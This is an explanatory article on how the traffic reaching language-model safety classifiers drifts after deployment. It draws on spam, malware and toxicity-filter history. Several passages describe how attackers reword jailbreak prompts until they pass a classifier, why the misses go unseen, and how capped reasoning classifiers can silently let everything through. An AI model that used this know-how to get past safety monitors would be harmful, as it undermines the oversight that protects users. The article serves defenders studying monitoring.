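# Drift in User Traffic After Deployment of Language-Model Safety Classifiers

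## What a safety classifier sees and how its traffic can change

A safety classifier, which many developers call a guard model, is a model that scores text for harm. Companies that offer chat assistants and other language-model products run these classifiers alongside the main model so that the system can block a dangerous request, cut off an answer or send a conversation to a human reviewer. A developer trains the classifier on labelled text, tunes it before launch, and then runs it on whatever people send.

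Drift is any change, after a classifier launches, in the traffic it receives or in what counts as harmful. New customers bring new languages and new tasks for the assistant, companies change what they allow, and some users look for wordings that get past the classifier. Operators respond mainly by retraining the classifier, adding newly found attacks to its training and test data, and labelling samples of live traffic. Each response suits some kinds of drift better than others.

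### Where the classifier sits and what it returns

A safety classifier can check the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced an early guard model from Meta that can do both. It sorts prompts and responses into risk categories and gives a binary decision.

Separate input and output classifiers can miss a harmful exchange when a user asks the main model to answer in coded language. An answer that calls chemical reagents "food flavorings" looks like cooking advice unless it is read with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced Anthropic's separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt while the model is still writing. In their production version, a probe on the main model's internal activations,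 which takes very little compute, scores all traffic, and about 5.5% of it goes on to a larger classifier. A false alarm from the probe uses some extra compute but does not by itself refuse the user anything, so the designers could let the probe flag freely.

Other systems score the whole conversation. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco labels each conversation on two separate questions: whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and whether harmful material appeared. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses, the first answer is yes and the second is no. If a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread that turns out to contain abuse, the answers are reversed.

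Every rate that follows depends on the unit counted, such as users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Anyone comparing two classifiers, or one classifier at two dates, has to check that both rates count the same thing.

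### The threshold and the error rates

Behind a yes-or-no verdict there is usually a number, and the threshold is the score above which the classifier flags a text. Four quantities describe what happens next:

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful.
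- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so someone has to choose a threshold before launch. Cunningham and colleagues based theirs on an acceptable refusal rate, setting the thresholds so that the system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. They then used attacks by hired red-teamers (people who try to break the safeguards on the developer's behalf) to measure how much harm still got through.

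Both systems had a target refusal rate of 0.1% on the same public data. On Anthropic's production traffic, the older pair of classifiers refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%, counting both correct and mistaken refusals. Both rates were below the target, which is better than exceeding it, but they differed by almost a factor of two. A threshold fixes the refusal rate only on the sample used to set it, and live traffic differs from that sample from the first day.

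### Three ways for traffic to change

Write x for a text and y for its correct label, harmful or harmless. Traffic at any moment is then a joint distribution P(x, y): the probability that the next item is text x with label y. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, the standard survey of the subject, define drift as any difference in this distribution between two points in time. The distribution splits in two ways, and the split shows what can move:

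P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Under covariate shift, the mix of texts, P(x), changes while the correct label for each text, given by P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose a hospital gives its nurses a chat assistant, and questions about the maximum safe dose of morphine go from rare to common. The questions are as harmless as before, but the classifier only approximates the correct labels, and it is least accurate where it had few training examples. Gama and colleagues call a change in P(x) virtual drift, and they note that earlier writers used that name for several different things.

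Under base-rate shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. The proportions of harmful and harmless messages change, but the messages within each class look as they did before. This could happen if a phone maker installed the assistant on every handset and millions of new people asked for the same recipes and email drafts as the existing users. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia detector that a clinic trains in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still uses in January, when the detector suddenly reports 5%. They also prove that if the texts within each class have not changed, a fixed classifier flags the same share of each class as before, so its recall and false positive rate stay the same.

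Concept drift, in the narrow sense that Gama and colleagues call "real", is a change in P(y | x), so the same text now deserves a different label. For example, a company might allow its assistant to write a mock phone message in the voice of the town's mayor, then forbid it after an election scandal. Berlin and Swanda give an example from Cisco's written definition of harassment, which grew to over 300 lines. One revision moved threats that serve phishing or fraud from harassment to non-violent crime, so a harassment classifier that had learned the old rule now mislabeled them.

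Changing a definition can change the labels on many texts. Berlin and Swanda had one language model label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, under several companies' definitions of non-violent crime. Depending on which two definitions were compared, the labels differed for 20.9% to 58.7% of conversations. The differences would be far smaller in ordinary traffic because HarmBench is full of borderline and bad requests, but borderline requests are the ones that take up the time of a classifier's owners.

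The three cases overlap more in practice than in theory. By Bayes' theorem, a change in the base rate also changes P(y | x) for any ambiguous text, even if the rules stay the same. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a cough, which is much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic. Similarly, a question about which cleaning products one should never mix, with no other context, is more likely to be ill-meant in a month when more of the people asking it intend harm.

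The distinction affects which repairs work. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested systems that act only on sufficiently confident predictions. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of an unadjusted system fell to 0.753. Reweighting by the exact new proportions restored it to 0.935, though the system then acted on only 45.5% of inputs. Reweighting could not correct for a change in the labelling rule alone, because the inputs looked the same as before. Fresh labels helped with a 5% shift of this kind but cut coverage roughly in half. Monitoring was also slow, and detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes.

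### A million messages a day

A classifier's precision depends heavily on the base rate of harmful messages. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and its classifier has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore open 1,899 flagged messages a day, and 47% of them are harmful.

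Now harmless users arrive, and harmful messages fall to 1 in 10,000 of the same daily volume. The classifier flags 90 of the 100 harmful messages and about 1,000 of the harmless ones. Precision drops to 8%, so reviewers close about eleven of every twelve cases as mistakes. By the lemma above, the classifier has not deteriorated, and a test on labelled examples from before launch would return the same recall and false positive rate as before.

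The result does not depend on holding the volume fixed. If the 1,000 harmful messages stay and the harmless traffic grows until the total is ten million, precision again comes to 8%, only this time with nearly 11,000 flags a day to read. In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

and when b is tiny the second term in the denominator decides almost everything. To get back to 47% in the diluted traffic, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, without losing any recall.

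Suppose next that a fifth of the harmless messages come from a new group of users, and that the classifier's false positive rate for them is 0.2%, double the rate for everyone else. The new users might write in a language that was rare in the training data.

| Traffic (1,000,000 messages a day) | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 harmful | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 harmful | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
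| 1 in 10,000 harmful, false positive rate doubled for a fifth of harmless traffic | 90 | 1,200 | 7% |

This change barely shows on the dashboard, where the overall false positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12% and precision falls by about one point. But the new group sends a fifth of the harmless messages and receives a third of the false flags, so its false positive rate is twice that of other users. Real gaps can be much wider. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's system blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry-related WildChat queries that the model itself had not refused. Cunningham and colleagues report that the same system refused 0.38% of production traffic overall.

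The same arithmetic offers a way to estimate the new base rate without any labels, which is the main idea of Lipton and colleagues. The operator knows r and f from tests before launch and can count the share of traffic that the classifier flags, so only b is missing:

b = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

In the second row of the table, this method gives 1 in 10,000, which is correct. In the third row it gives about 3 in 10,000, three times the true rate, because the extra false alarms from the new group are counted as extra harm. The method is sound when only the base rate has changed, but an operator seldom knows whether that is the case.

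Base rates this low are common. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warned that its estimates may change significantly as its methods mature and its users' behavior changes. Low base rates are also an old problem in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care about the alarms.

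This also assumes that people agree on which messages are harmful. Berlin and Swanda put the base rate of harassment at 0.88% of conversations, or about 9 per 1,000. When two leading language models applied a one-paragraph definition of harassment to WildChat conversations, they disagreed about the user's intent in 24 per 1,000. With the full written definition, they disagreed in 1 per 1,000. Under the short definition, the models disagreed more often than harassment occurred, so a classifier's measured precision would have depended heavily on which model did the labelling.

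### Drift that depends on the classifier

The changes described so far, such as the hospital buying its nurses an assistant, did not depend on the classifier's threshold. People who want harmful help, however, adapt to the classifier. When a request is refused, they reword it and keep the wording that works, so the harmful texts that arrive next month depend on the decisions the classifier made this month. This is adversarial drift, and it usually produces jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent.

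In the notation above, adversarial drift can look like covariate shift, because new texts appear and each has the label it would always have had. The difference is that senders choose the new texts to get past the classifier. Suppose harmful requests come in ten equally common phrasings and the classifier catches nine of them, for a recall of 90%. An accidental change in the mix of phrasings would probably move recall a little, up or down. If the senders learn which phrasing gets through and all switch to it, recall drops to zero.

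Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supply the mathematics for data that respond to the model. Let θ stand for the classifier's parameters. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the smallest average error on one fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use, and measure the error there:

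PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a text with its label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong score. Because θ appears twice, a developer who improves the classifier on last month's traffic also changes next month's traffic. Strategic classification, in which people change their own features to get a better decision, is a special case of this framework. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) groups adversarial attacks with strategic classification.

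Perdomo and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The final model is then the best fit for the traffic that results from deploying it. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

Jailbreaks fit the conditions poorly. The loss of a large neural network is not convex in its parameters, and a slight change to a classifier can lead attackers to adopt an entirely new trick. The framework also assumes that a given model produces the same traffic every time it is deployed, but attackers remember what worked and tell each other, a repeated game that operators of spam filters know well. The theory therefore explains why adversarial drift is a separate problem, but it gives operators little reason to expect that they will ever finish retraining.

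### Why misses stay out of sight

False alarms are easier to notice than misses. They land in a reviewer's queue or annoy a user who asked something innocent, and Berlin and Swanda observe that customers disable a system that blocks too many legitimate conversations. Reviewers usually read only flagged traffic, so they don't see the misses, and a user who got the forbidden answer has no reason to complain.

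*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) points out that a verdict of "safe" can be wrong only by letting harm through, and a verdict of "unsafe" only by blocking something harmless. Every miss is therefore in the traffic that passed, and if a new kind of harm arrives that the classifier fails to recognise, the number of blocked messages stays the same. Sandoval and Topcu added ten categories of harm, one at a time, to traffic that Meta's Llama-Guard-3 screened. The resulting errors were mostly misses, with miss rates from 10.5% to 40.9% and over-blocking rates from zero to 7%.

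Most methods for handling drift rely on true labels, which usually never arrive for messages that a safety classifier has passed. Gama and colleagues describe a normal cycle in which a model makes a prediction, its error is diagnosed once the true label comes in, and the model is then updated. They allow that labels may come late or never. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has slipped from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until somebody supplies labels. Leong also found that limits on output length can cause classifiers to miss harmful messages. Some operators use reasoning models as classifiers and cap their output to save money. With a cap of 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), three such models used all their tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no valid score in 100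 attempts each. The software filled in a default score. If that default is low, every message passes, and operators could mistake the fall in flags for a fall in harmful traffic.

Reviewing every flagged message, however carefully, cannot show whether the classifier is missing more harmful messages or fewer are being sent. At the earlier example service, where 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, a new jailbreak might lower recall from 90% to 60%. Reviewers would then find 600 harmful messages a day among the flags, down from 900, along with the same 999 false alarms. They would find the same numbers, to within a single flag, if recall had stayed at 90% and the number of harmful messages had fallen by a third. But 400 harmful messages a day would get through in the first case and 67 in the second. Operators can distinguish the two cases only by labeling traffic that the classifier passed. At the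 original 90% recall, a reviewer who picked passed messages at random would read about 10,000 of them for each miss, so operators look for more efficient ways to sample.

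## Spam, malware and banned hashtags: filters against adapting opponents, 2003 to 2019

When a spam filter misses a message, the recipient usually notices and can complain. Email providers and social networks therefore saw their filters' misses more clearly than operators of safety classifiers do, but their filters still became less accurate over time. Their experience, together with research on malware, is the longest record of how classifiers perform against opponents who adapt.

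### Spam in a working mailbox

In the early 2000s, most researchers treated spam filtering as sorting a fixed collection of messages. Fawcett (2003), in *“In vivo” spam filtering*, argued that filtering a live mail account is harder because the share of spam keeps changing, missed spam and wrongly blocked mail do unequal harm, and the senders adapt.

Spam's share of email varied widely. Fawcett cites Kristian Eide, who counted his own mail for a month and found that spam made up between 32% and 90% of a day's messages. Changes elsewhere on the internet caused some of the swings. In 2002, many unprotected mail servers came online in Asia, mainly in Korea and China, and spammers sent so much mail through them that some internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain countries.

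Losing a job offer is worse than seeing one more advertisement. Ken Schneider of the filtering company BrightMail argued that blocking even a little real mail defeats the purpose of a filter, since users then have to search their spam folders. Fawcett put the costs and the changing share of spam together. Suppose that blocking a real message is ten times as bad as delivering a spam message, and let p be the share of spam. The weight that missed spam deserves in judging a filter is then

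p / (p + 10 · (1 − p))

This comes to 4% on Eide's lightest day for spam and 47% on the heaviest. An operator should care almost only about false alarms on the light day, but about false alarms and missed spam nearly equally on the heavy day. The best filter or threshold could therefore change within a month.

Spam topics also changed. In April 2003 spammers flooded inboxes with offers of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", and within months most of the words peculiar to that campaign no longer helped identify spam. By the definitions given earlier this is covariate shift, since an unsolicited advertisement for playing cards is spam in any month. But the less of a message's meaning a filter can use, the more a change of topic looks like a change in what counts as spam. The filters of the time mostly counted words, so for them "assistance" became a sign of spam only when people began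 asking for assistance in moving money out of Nigeria.

Spammers also changed their wording on purpose. They broke up telltale words with punctuation or invisible formatting code, and they padded messages with ordinary English. Some filters then stripped out the stray punctuation and counted it as further evidence of spam. Fawcett expected spammers to get around any new technique eventually, and suggested that defenders hide their methods, use deception, or deploy updates faster. His measurements show that the share of spam fluctuates widely, but they come from a handful of mailboxes and are weak evidence about a typical user.

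### The spammer's best reply

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled the contest between spam filter and spammer as a game scored in points. The filter gains a point for each message it classifies correctly, loses a point for each spam message it delivers, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each real message it blocks. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses points for every change made to it. Without that penalty, the spammer could gain points by rewriting a message so heavily that it no longer sold anything.

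The filter in their game is naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam. It gives each word a score, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in real mail, adds up the scores, and flags any message whose total exceeds a threshold. Call the excess over the threshold the gap. The spammer's best reply is to solve a small shopping problem:

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total reduction in score ≥ gap

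The spammer looks for the changes that would get the message past the filter with the smallest loss of points, and makes them if that loss is less than the 20 points at stake. Otherwise the spammer sends the message unchanged. Suppose a message scores 6 above the filter's threshold, and each harmless word added lowers the score by 2 but reduces the spammer's gain by 1 point. Three added words are enough, which leaves the spammer a gain of 17 points. A message so blatant that it needs 25 added words is not worth disguising, because the spammer would lose more points than getting it through would gain.

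The filter can answer by running the same calculation backwards. For each incoming message x′, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′

After the filter is adjusted to expect disguised spam, it treats a message just below the threshold as suspicious if it contains some oddly innocent words, because many disguised spam messages would end up there. The adjustment can also clear real mail. If a message looks like spam but a spammer could easily have disguised it, the lack of disguise suggests that it is genuine.

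Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 real messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. They simulated a spammer who could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters' worth of words, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. With the penalty for blocking real mail set at 10, the filters missed these numbers of spam messages:

| Spammer's tactic | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the adjusted filter |
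|---|---|---|
| None | 94 of 481 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Swapping in synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. The adjusted filter recovered all of the loss when the spammer added words and most of it when the spammer used synonyms. It blocked at most one real message, compared with two for the ordinary filter.

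The contest did not settle when both sides kept adapting. In the version with added words, the filter's average score alternated between two values from round to round. After spammers filled their messages with a set of innocent words, the retrained filter stopped treating those words as innocent. The spammers then switched to other words, the first set disappeared from spam, and the next retraining led the filter to treat it as innocent again. Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem excludes such behavior by assumption, since a modest change in the filter made the spammers replace their whole vocabulary.

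Several of the game's assumptions fail in practice. The game assumes that each side knows the other's costs, that the spammer knows the exact score of every word, that there is only one spammer, and that the training data is clean. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the spammer's perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker might reverse-engineer a classifier instead. The assumption about the defender's knowledge is just as doubtful. The adjusted filter did so well because it had a complete list of the spammer's possible moves and their costs, and it could not have handled a spammer who put the text into an image. Dalvi and colleagues expected that people would always have to intervene regularly, for example to give the filter new features.

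### Response time at Facebook

In that game a turn takes no time. On a live network it can take hours or days, and harm accumulates while the defenders prepare their move. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, described the software that screened activity on Facebook, which by March 2011 ran 25 billion checks a day. They divided the contest with spammers and phishers into a repeating cycle:

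- Attack: the campaign has begun and nobody has noticed it.
- Detect: the system has noticed, but the defenders are still building a response, so the campaign goes on.
- Defense: the response works, and the attackers have not yet realised it.
- Mutate: the attackers have realised it and are looking for a way around.

Defenders want the Attack and Detect phases to be short and the Defense and Mutate phases to be long. Training a new model is part of Detect, so slow retraining gives attackers more time even if the resulting model is excellent.

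Delays in blocking a phishing attack give it time to spread. An attacker uses a stolen account to send the owner's friends a link to a fake login page, and each friend who enters a password becomes another sender. In one campaign that Stein and colleagues plotted hour by hour, the number of messages grew rapidly until the system detected the attack in hour 8. They argued that a classifier with a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000. Engineers who spend the extra day refining one classifier also neglect other attacks, and their training data becomes outdated while they work.

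Much of the system was designed to meet this need for speed. At first, engineers had to write, review and test code for every new classifier feature, then send it to thousands of machines. Facebook then built a small programming language that let analysts load new features and rules without restarting anything. The fastest counters, such as the number of times a link had appeared in the past hour, updated within 10 to 15 milliseconds. Features that needed a whole day's data could lag by a day.

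Stein and colleagues also chose features partly by how much it would cost an attacker to change them. Early phishers used predictable subject lines. When Facebook filtered those, the phishers added punctuation, formatting code and images at almost no cost. Facebook then filtered on user reports and the IP addresses that messages came from. To get past the address checks, attackers had to route their messages through networks of hijacked computers, which cost much more than changing a message's contents.

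Another tactic was to hide the response from the attacker. A suspected phisher could still see the phishing messages on the site, but the intended victims could not, so the phisher had little reason to change anything. A chat assistant can't easily do this, because the user sees a refusal immediately and the defense lasts only a moment.

Facebook measured its classifiers partly by leaving a small group of users unprotected. The system scored these users' activity as usual but took no action, so analysts could check, for instance, whether people rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labelled unwanted. This gives a good estimate of precision, but it lets flagged material through, which is easier to accept for friend requests than for instructions on making a weapon. It also doesn't find material the classifier missed, for which Facebook relied on users who marked messages as spam.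 Attackers tried to manipulate those reports too, so Facebook tracked how reliable each reporter was.

Models could fail without any attacker. Stein and colleagues noted that a change to the site's interface sometimes broke a model by altering what a feature meant, so the system had to monitor model quality and retrain models when necessary. They gave no figures for how long each phase lasted before and after their changes, and they based their case for speed on reasoning and experience with particular attacks.

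### Banned hashtags on Instagram

A hashtag ban matches one exact string, so a user can avoid it by changing a letter. Instagram restricted hashtags that people used to share material promoting eating disorders, and Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied how users responded. Georgia Tech's summary of the work, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), describes how users moved to variant spellings, which gave them more content to view and engage with. Posts under the variants mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

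In *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) examined more than two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time. Evasion may not be the only reason. Stewart and colleagues point out that a distinctive way of writing also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. A filter's operator would see the same drift in either case, but only evasion gives users a reason to change their spelling again after each new block.

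It is less clear that the ban made anyone worse. The people who learn a new spelling are probably the most committed members, so posts under the variants could be darker only because casual users dropped out. Either way, the traffic that remains after a block can be more serious than the traffic before it, and the filter's old list of terms no longer matches it.

Chancellor suggested leaving the hashtags searchable and either showing links to help organisations to anyone who selected them or offering recovery-related terms in the search box. This would also keep more of the posts under labels the company can already count. Platforms still ban tags, however. TikTok banned #SkinnyTok in 2025 after European regulators warned that it promoted extreme weight loss, and Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists* (2025) reported that similar material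 was still plentiful.

### How random splits flatter malware detectors

To measure how quickly a classifier's performance declines, researchers need a large set of dated and labelled examples. In 2003, Fawcett knew of no standard collection like this for spam. Android malware researchers later had one in AndroZoo, a public archive of millions of apps. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) used 129,728 of these apps to retest two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. The apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016, and about 10% were malware.

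Researchers usually test malware detectors with ten-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the apps, divide them into ten parts, train the detector on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat this for each part. Because malware comes in families of near-copies, shuffling gives almost every family in the test set a relative in the training set, including families that did not exist until the final month. In real use, a detector has to classify new families without having seen their relatives.

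Pendlebury and colleagues compared this test with one that trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. They scored both with F1, which combines precision and recall into a single number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time-ordered, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
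| Shuffled, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Time-ordered, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The lower half of the table shows how an unrealistic base rate can hide the decline. When 90% of the apps in training and testing are malware, both detectors still have high F1 scores after two years, but a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 (precision 0.9, recall 1). In the time-ordered test, DREBIN scored slightly below that and MaMaDroid slightly above. The best published result for MaMaDroid, an F1 of 0.99, came from a collection that was 86% malware.

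From this Pendlebury and colleagues derived three rules for a fair test:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can score well by recognising which version of Android an app was written for.
- The share of malware in the test data must match its share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android.

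They also proposed a measure called area under time. It takes a score such as F1 for each month of the test period and averages each pair of neighboring months:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(k + 1) + f(k)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.7, the same as one that scores 0.7 every month. The monthly curve is still worth looking at because it shows that the first detector is getting worse. Over 24 months, DREBIN's AUT for F1 was 0.58, MaMaDroid's was 0.32, and a neural network using DREBIN's features reached 0.64. DREBIN beat the neural network for the first few months and then fell behind. MaMaDroid would have looked like the best of the three based on the F1 scores in the original papers.

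Most of the decline came from missed malware. Over the two test years, DREBIN raised 965 false alarms and missed 3,851 malicious apps, while MaMaDroid raised 274 and missed 5,689. Anyone who checked only the apps MaMaDroid flagged might have been reassured by its AUT of 0.77 for precision, but its AUT for recall was 0.20.

Retraining helped, and a small number of labels went a long way. Each month Pendlebury and colleagues selected the apps that a detector was least sure about, added their true labels to the training data, and trained again:

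| Share of apps labelled each month | Labels over two years | DREBIN, AUT for F1 | MaMaDroid, AUT for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave DREBIN more than half of the possible improvement. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the 1% (709 apps) takes about nine days, and labelling everything takes 900 days, which is longer than the test period. Even with every label, neither detector regained its score on the shuffled data.

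A real operator would probably do somewhat worse. The labels in this experiment came from antivirus programs, whose verdicts take about a year to settle, so anyone retraining every month would have to use less reliable labels. Pendlebury and colleagues also left out the roughly 13% of apps that only a few antivirus programs flagged, and such borderline cases tend to be the hardest to classify. Choosing apps for which the detector has low confidence also misses new malware that it classifies as harmless with high confidence.

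Later work has found the same decline, and researchers have since run time-ordered tests on toxicity models and jailbreak detectors. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found clear deterioration over time in what they believe is the largest Android malware collection of its kind. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% accuracy on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021. A system of language-model agents, which was not trained on the older apps, kept its accuracy between about 87% and 92% over the same period, though its recall fell to about 77% on apps from 2021. The agents' results may be inflated, because a language model in use in 2026 was probably trained on a good deal of text about the malware of 2017 to 2021, which would break the rule that training data must be older than test data.

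## Toxicity classifiers and the passage of time, 2017 to 2026

Classifiers of abusive language are the closest predecessors of today's guard models. The best known is Perspective, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in February 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defined roughly as rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion. To train it, Google and Jigsaw collected millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them. The New York Times and El País adopted Perspective, and Jigsaw (2021) reported that it was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021.

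The first published attack came within weeks. On 24 February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine abusive phrases from the service's demonstration page, where they scored between 79% and 91%. After small edits that left the insults readable, the phrases scored between 2% and 20%. An edit that disguised a word in one phrase usually worked in others too, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of such edits. The classifier also gave high scores to harmless phrases. When Hosseini and colleagues negated the insults, the scores only fell to between 65% and 84%.

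A test of nine phrases can't measure how often real commenters evaded the filter, but it does isolate evasion, because the language and topics had no time to change. To measure ordinary language change, researchers needed large collections of dated comments, preferably from people who had no filter to evade.

### Three measurements of decay

Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) used such a collection in *Time of Your Hate*, from Contro l'odio, a website that maps hate speech against immigrants, Muslims and Roma on Italian Twitter. The site counts hateful tweets but does not remove them, so users gain nothing by evading it. They trained two classifiers on 11,009 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. One was AlBERTo, a neural language model pre-trained on Italian tweets, and the other was a support vector machine,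 an older and simpler method. Over those months AlBERTo's F1 for hateful tweets fell from 0.557 to 0.330, and the support vector machine's fell from 0.540 to 0.256.

This fall in F1 is not evidence that AlBERTo had become worse at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones. The share of hateful tweets in the test data also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%, which by itself lowers precision and therefore F1. If AlBERTo's recall and false positive rate had stayed at their September values, the lower share of hateful tweets in February would still have reduced F1 to about 0.32, which is almost what Florio and colleagues measured. By February, AlBERTo was flagging a larger share of both hateful and harmless tweets. Its recall rose from 0.535 to 0.707, and the published figures imply that its false positive rate rose from about 17% to about 24%.

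Florio and colleagues acknowledge that the lower share of hate was likely a factor. They also suspect that the people labelling the tweets became less consistent because the examples in their guidelines came from earlier years. If so, inconsistent labelling caused some of the apparent drift.

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, used 256,173 comments that readers had sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators read every comment before publication and rejected about 6.5%. Justen and colleagues trained one classifier on comments from the first year, and a second on the same number of comments drawn from the whole period. They then tested both on comments from November 2019 onward that neither had seen. The first classifier had an overall F1 of 0.590 and the second 0.632, and the gap between them widened when the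 pandemic arrived:

| Test month | Trained on the first year | Trained on the whole period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in the comments from March and April 2020 but was not in the first classifier's training data. Both classifiers represented a comment by its use of the 3,000 most common words and word pairs, so neither could infer the meaning of a new word.

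The second classifier also declined over the eight months, by 0.12 compared with 0.18 for the first. The second was partly out of date itself because only a third of its training comments came from the test period, but the June 2020 comments may also have been harder to classify. A changing base rate may have contributed here too, since Justen and colleagues balanced accepted and rejected comments across the whole collection rather than within each month. The gap between the two classifiers, which never exceeded 0.12, is a more cautious measure of how much old training data reduced performance.

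Justen and colleagues found larger losses in a second experiment, in which they split the collection into five four-month periods, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 dropped by up to 0.31 when a classifier was tested on later comments, but barely or not at all on earlier ones. They suggest this is because news stories build on older stories, so recent comments still contain much of the old vocabulary.

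Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared shuffled and time-ordered tests on five collections in four languages. They kept the share of abusive posts the same in training and test data, which removes the base-rate problem. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 for abusive posts and the F1 for harmless ones:

| Collection | Time covered | Shuffled | Time-ordered | Drop |
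|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 | 0.169 |
| Italian, immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 | 0.097 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.007 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.008 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.005 |

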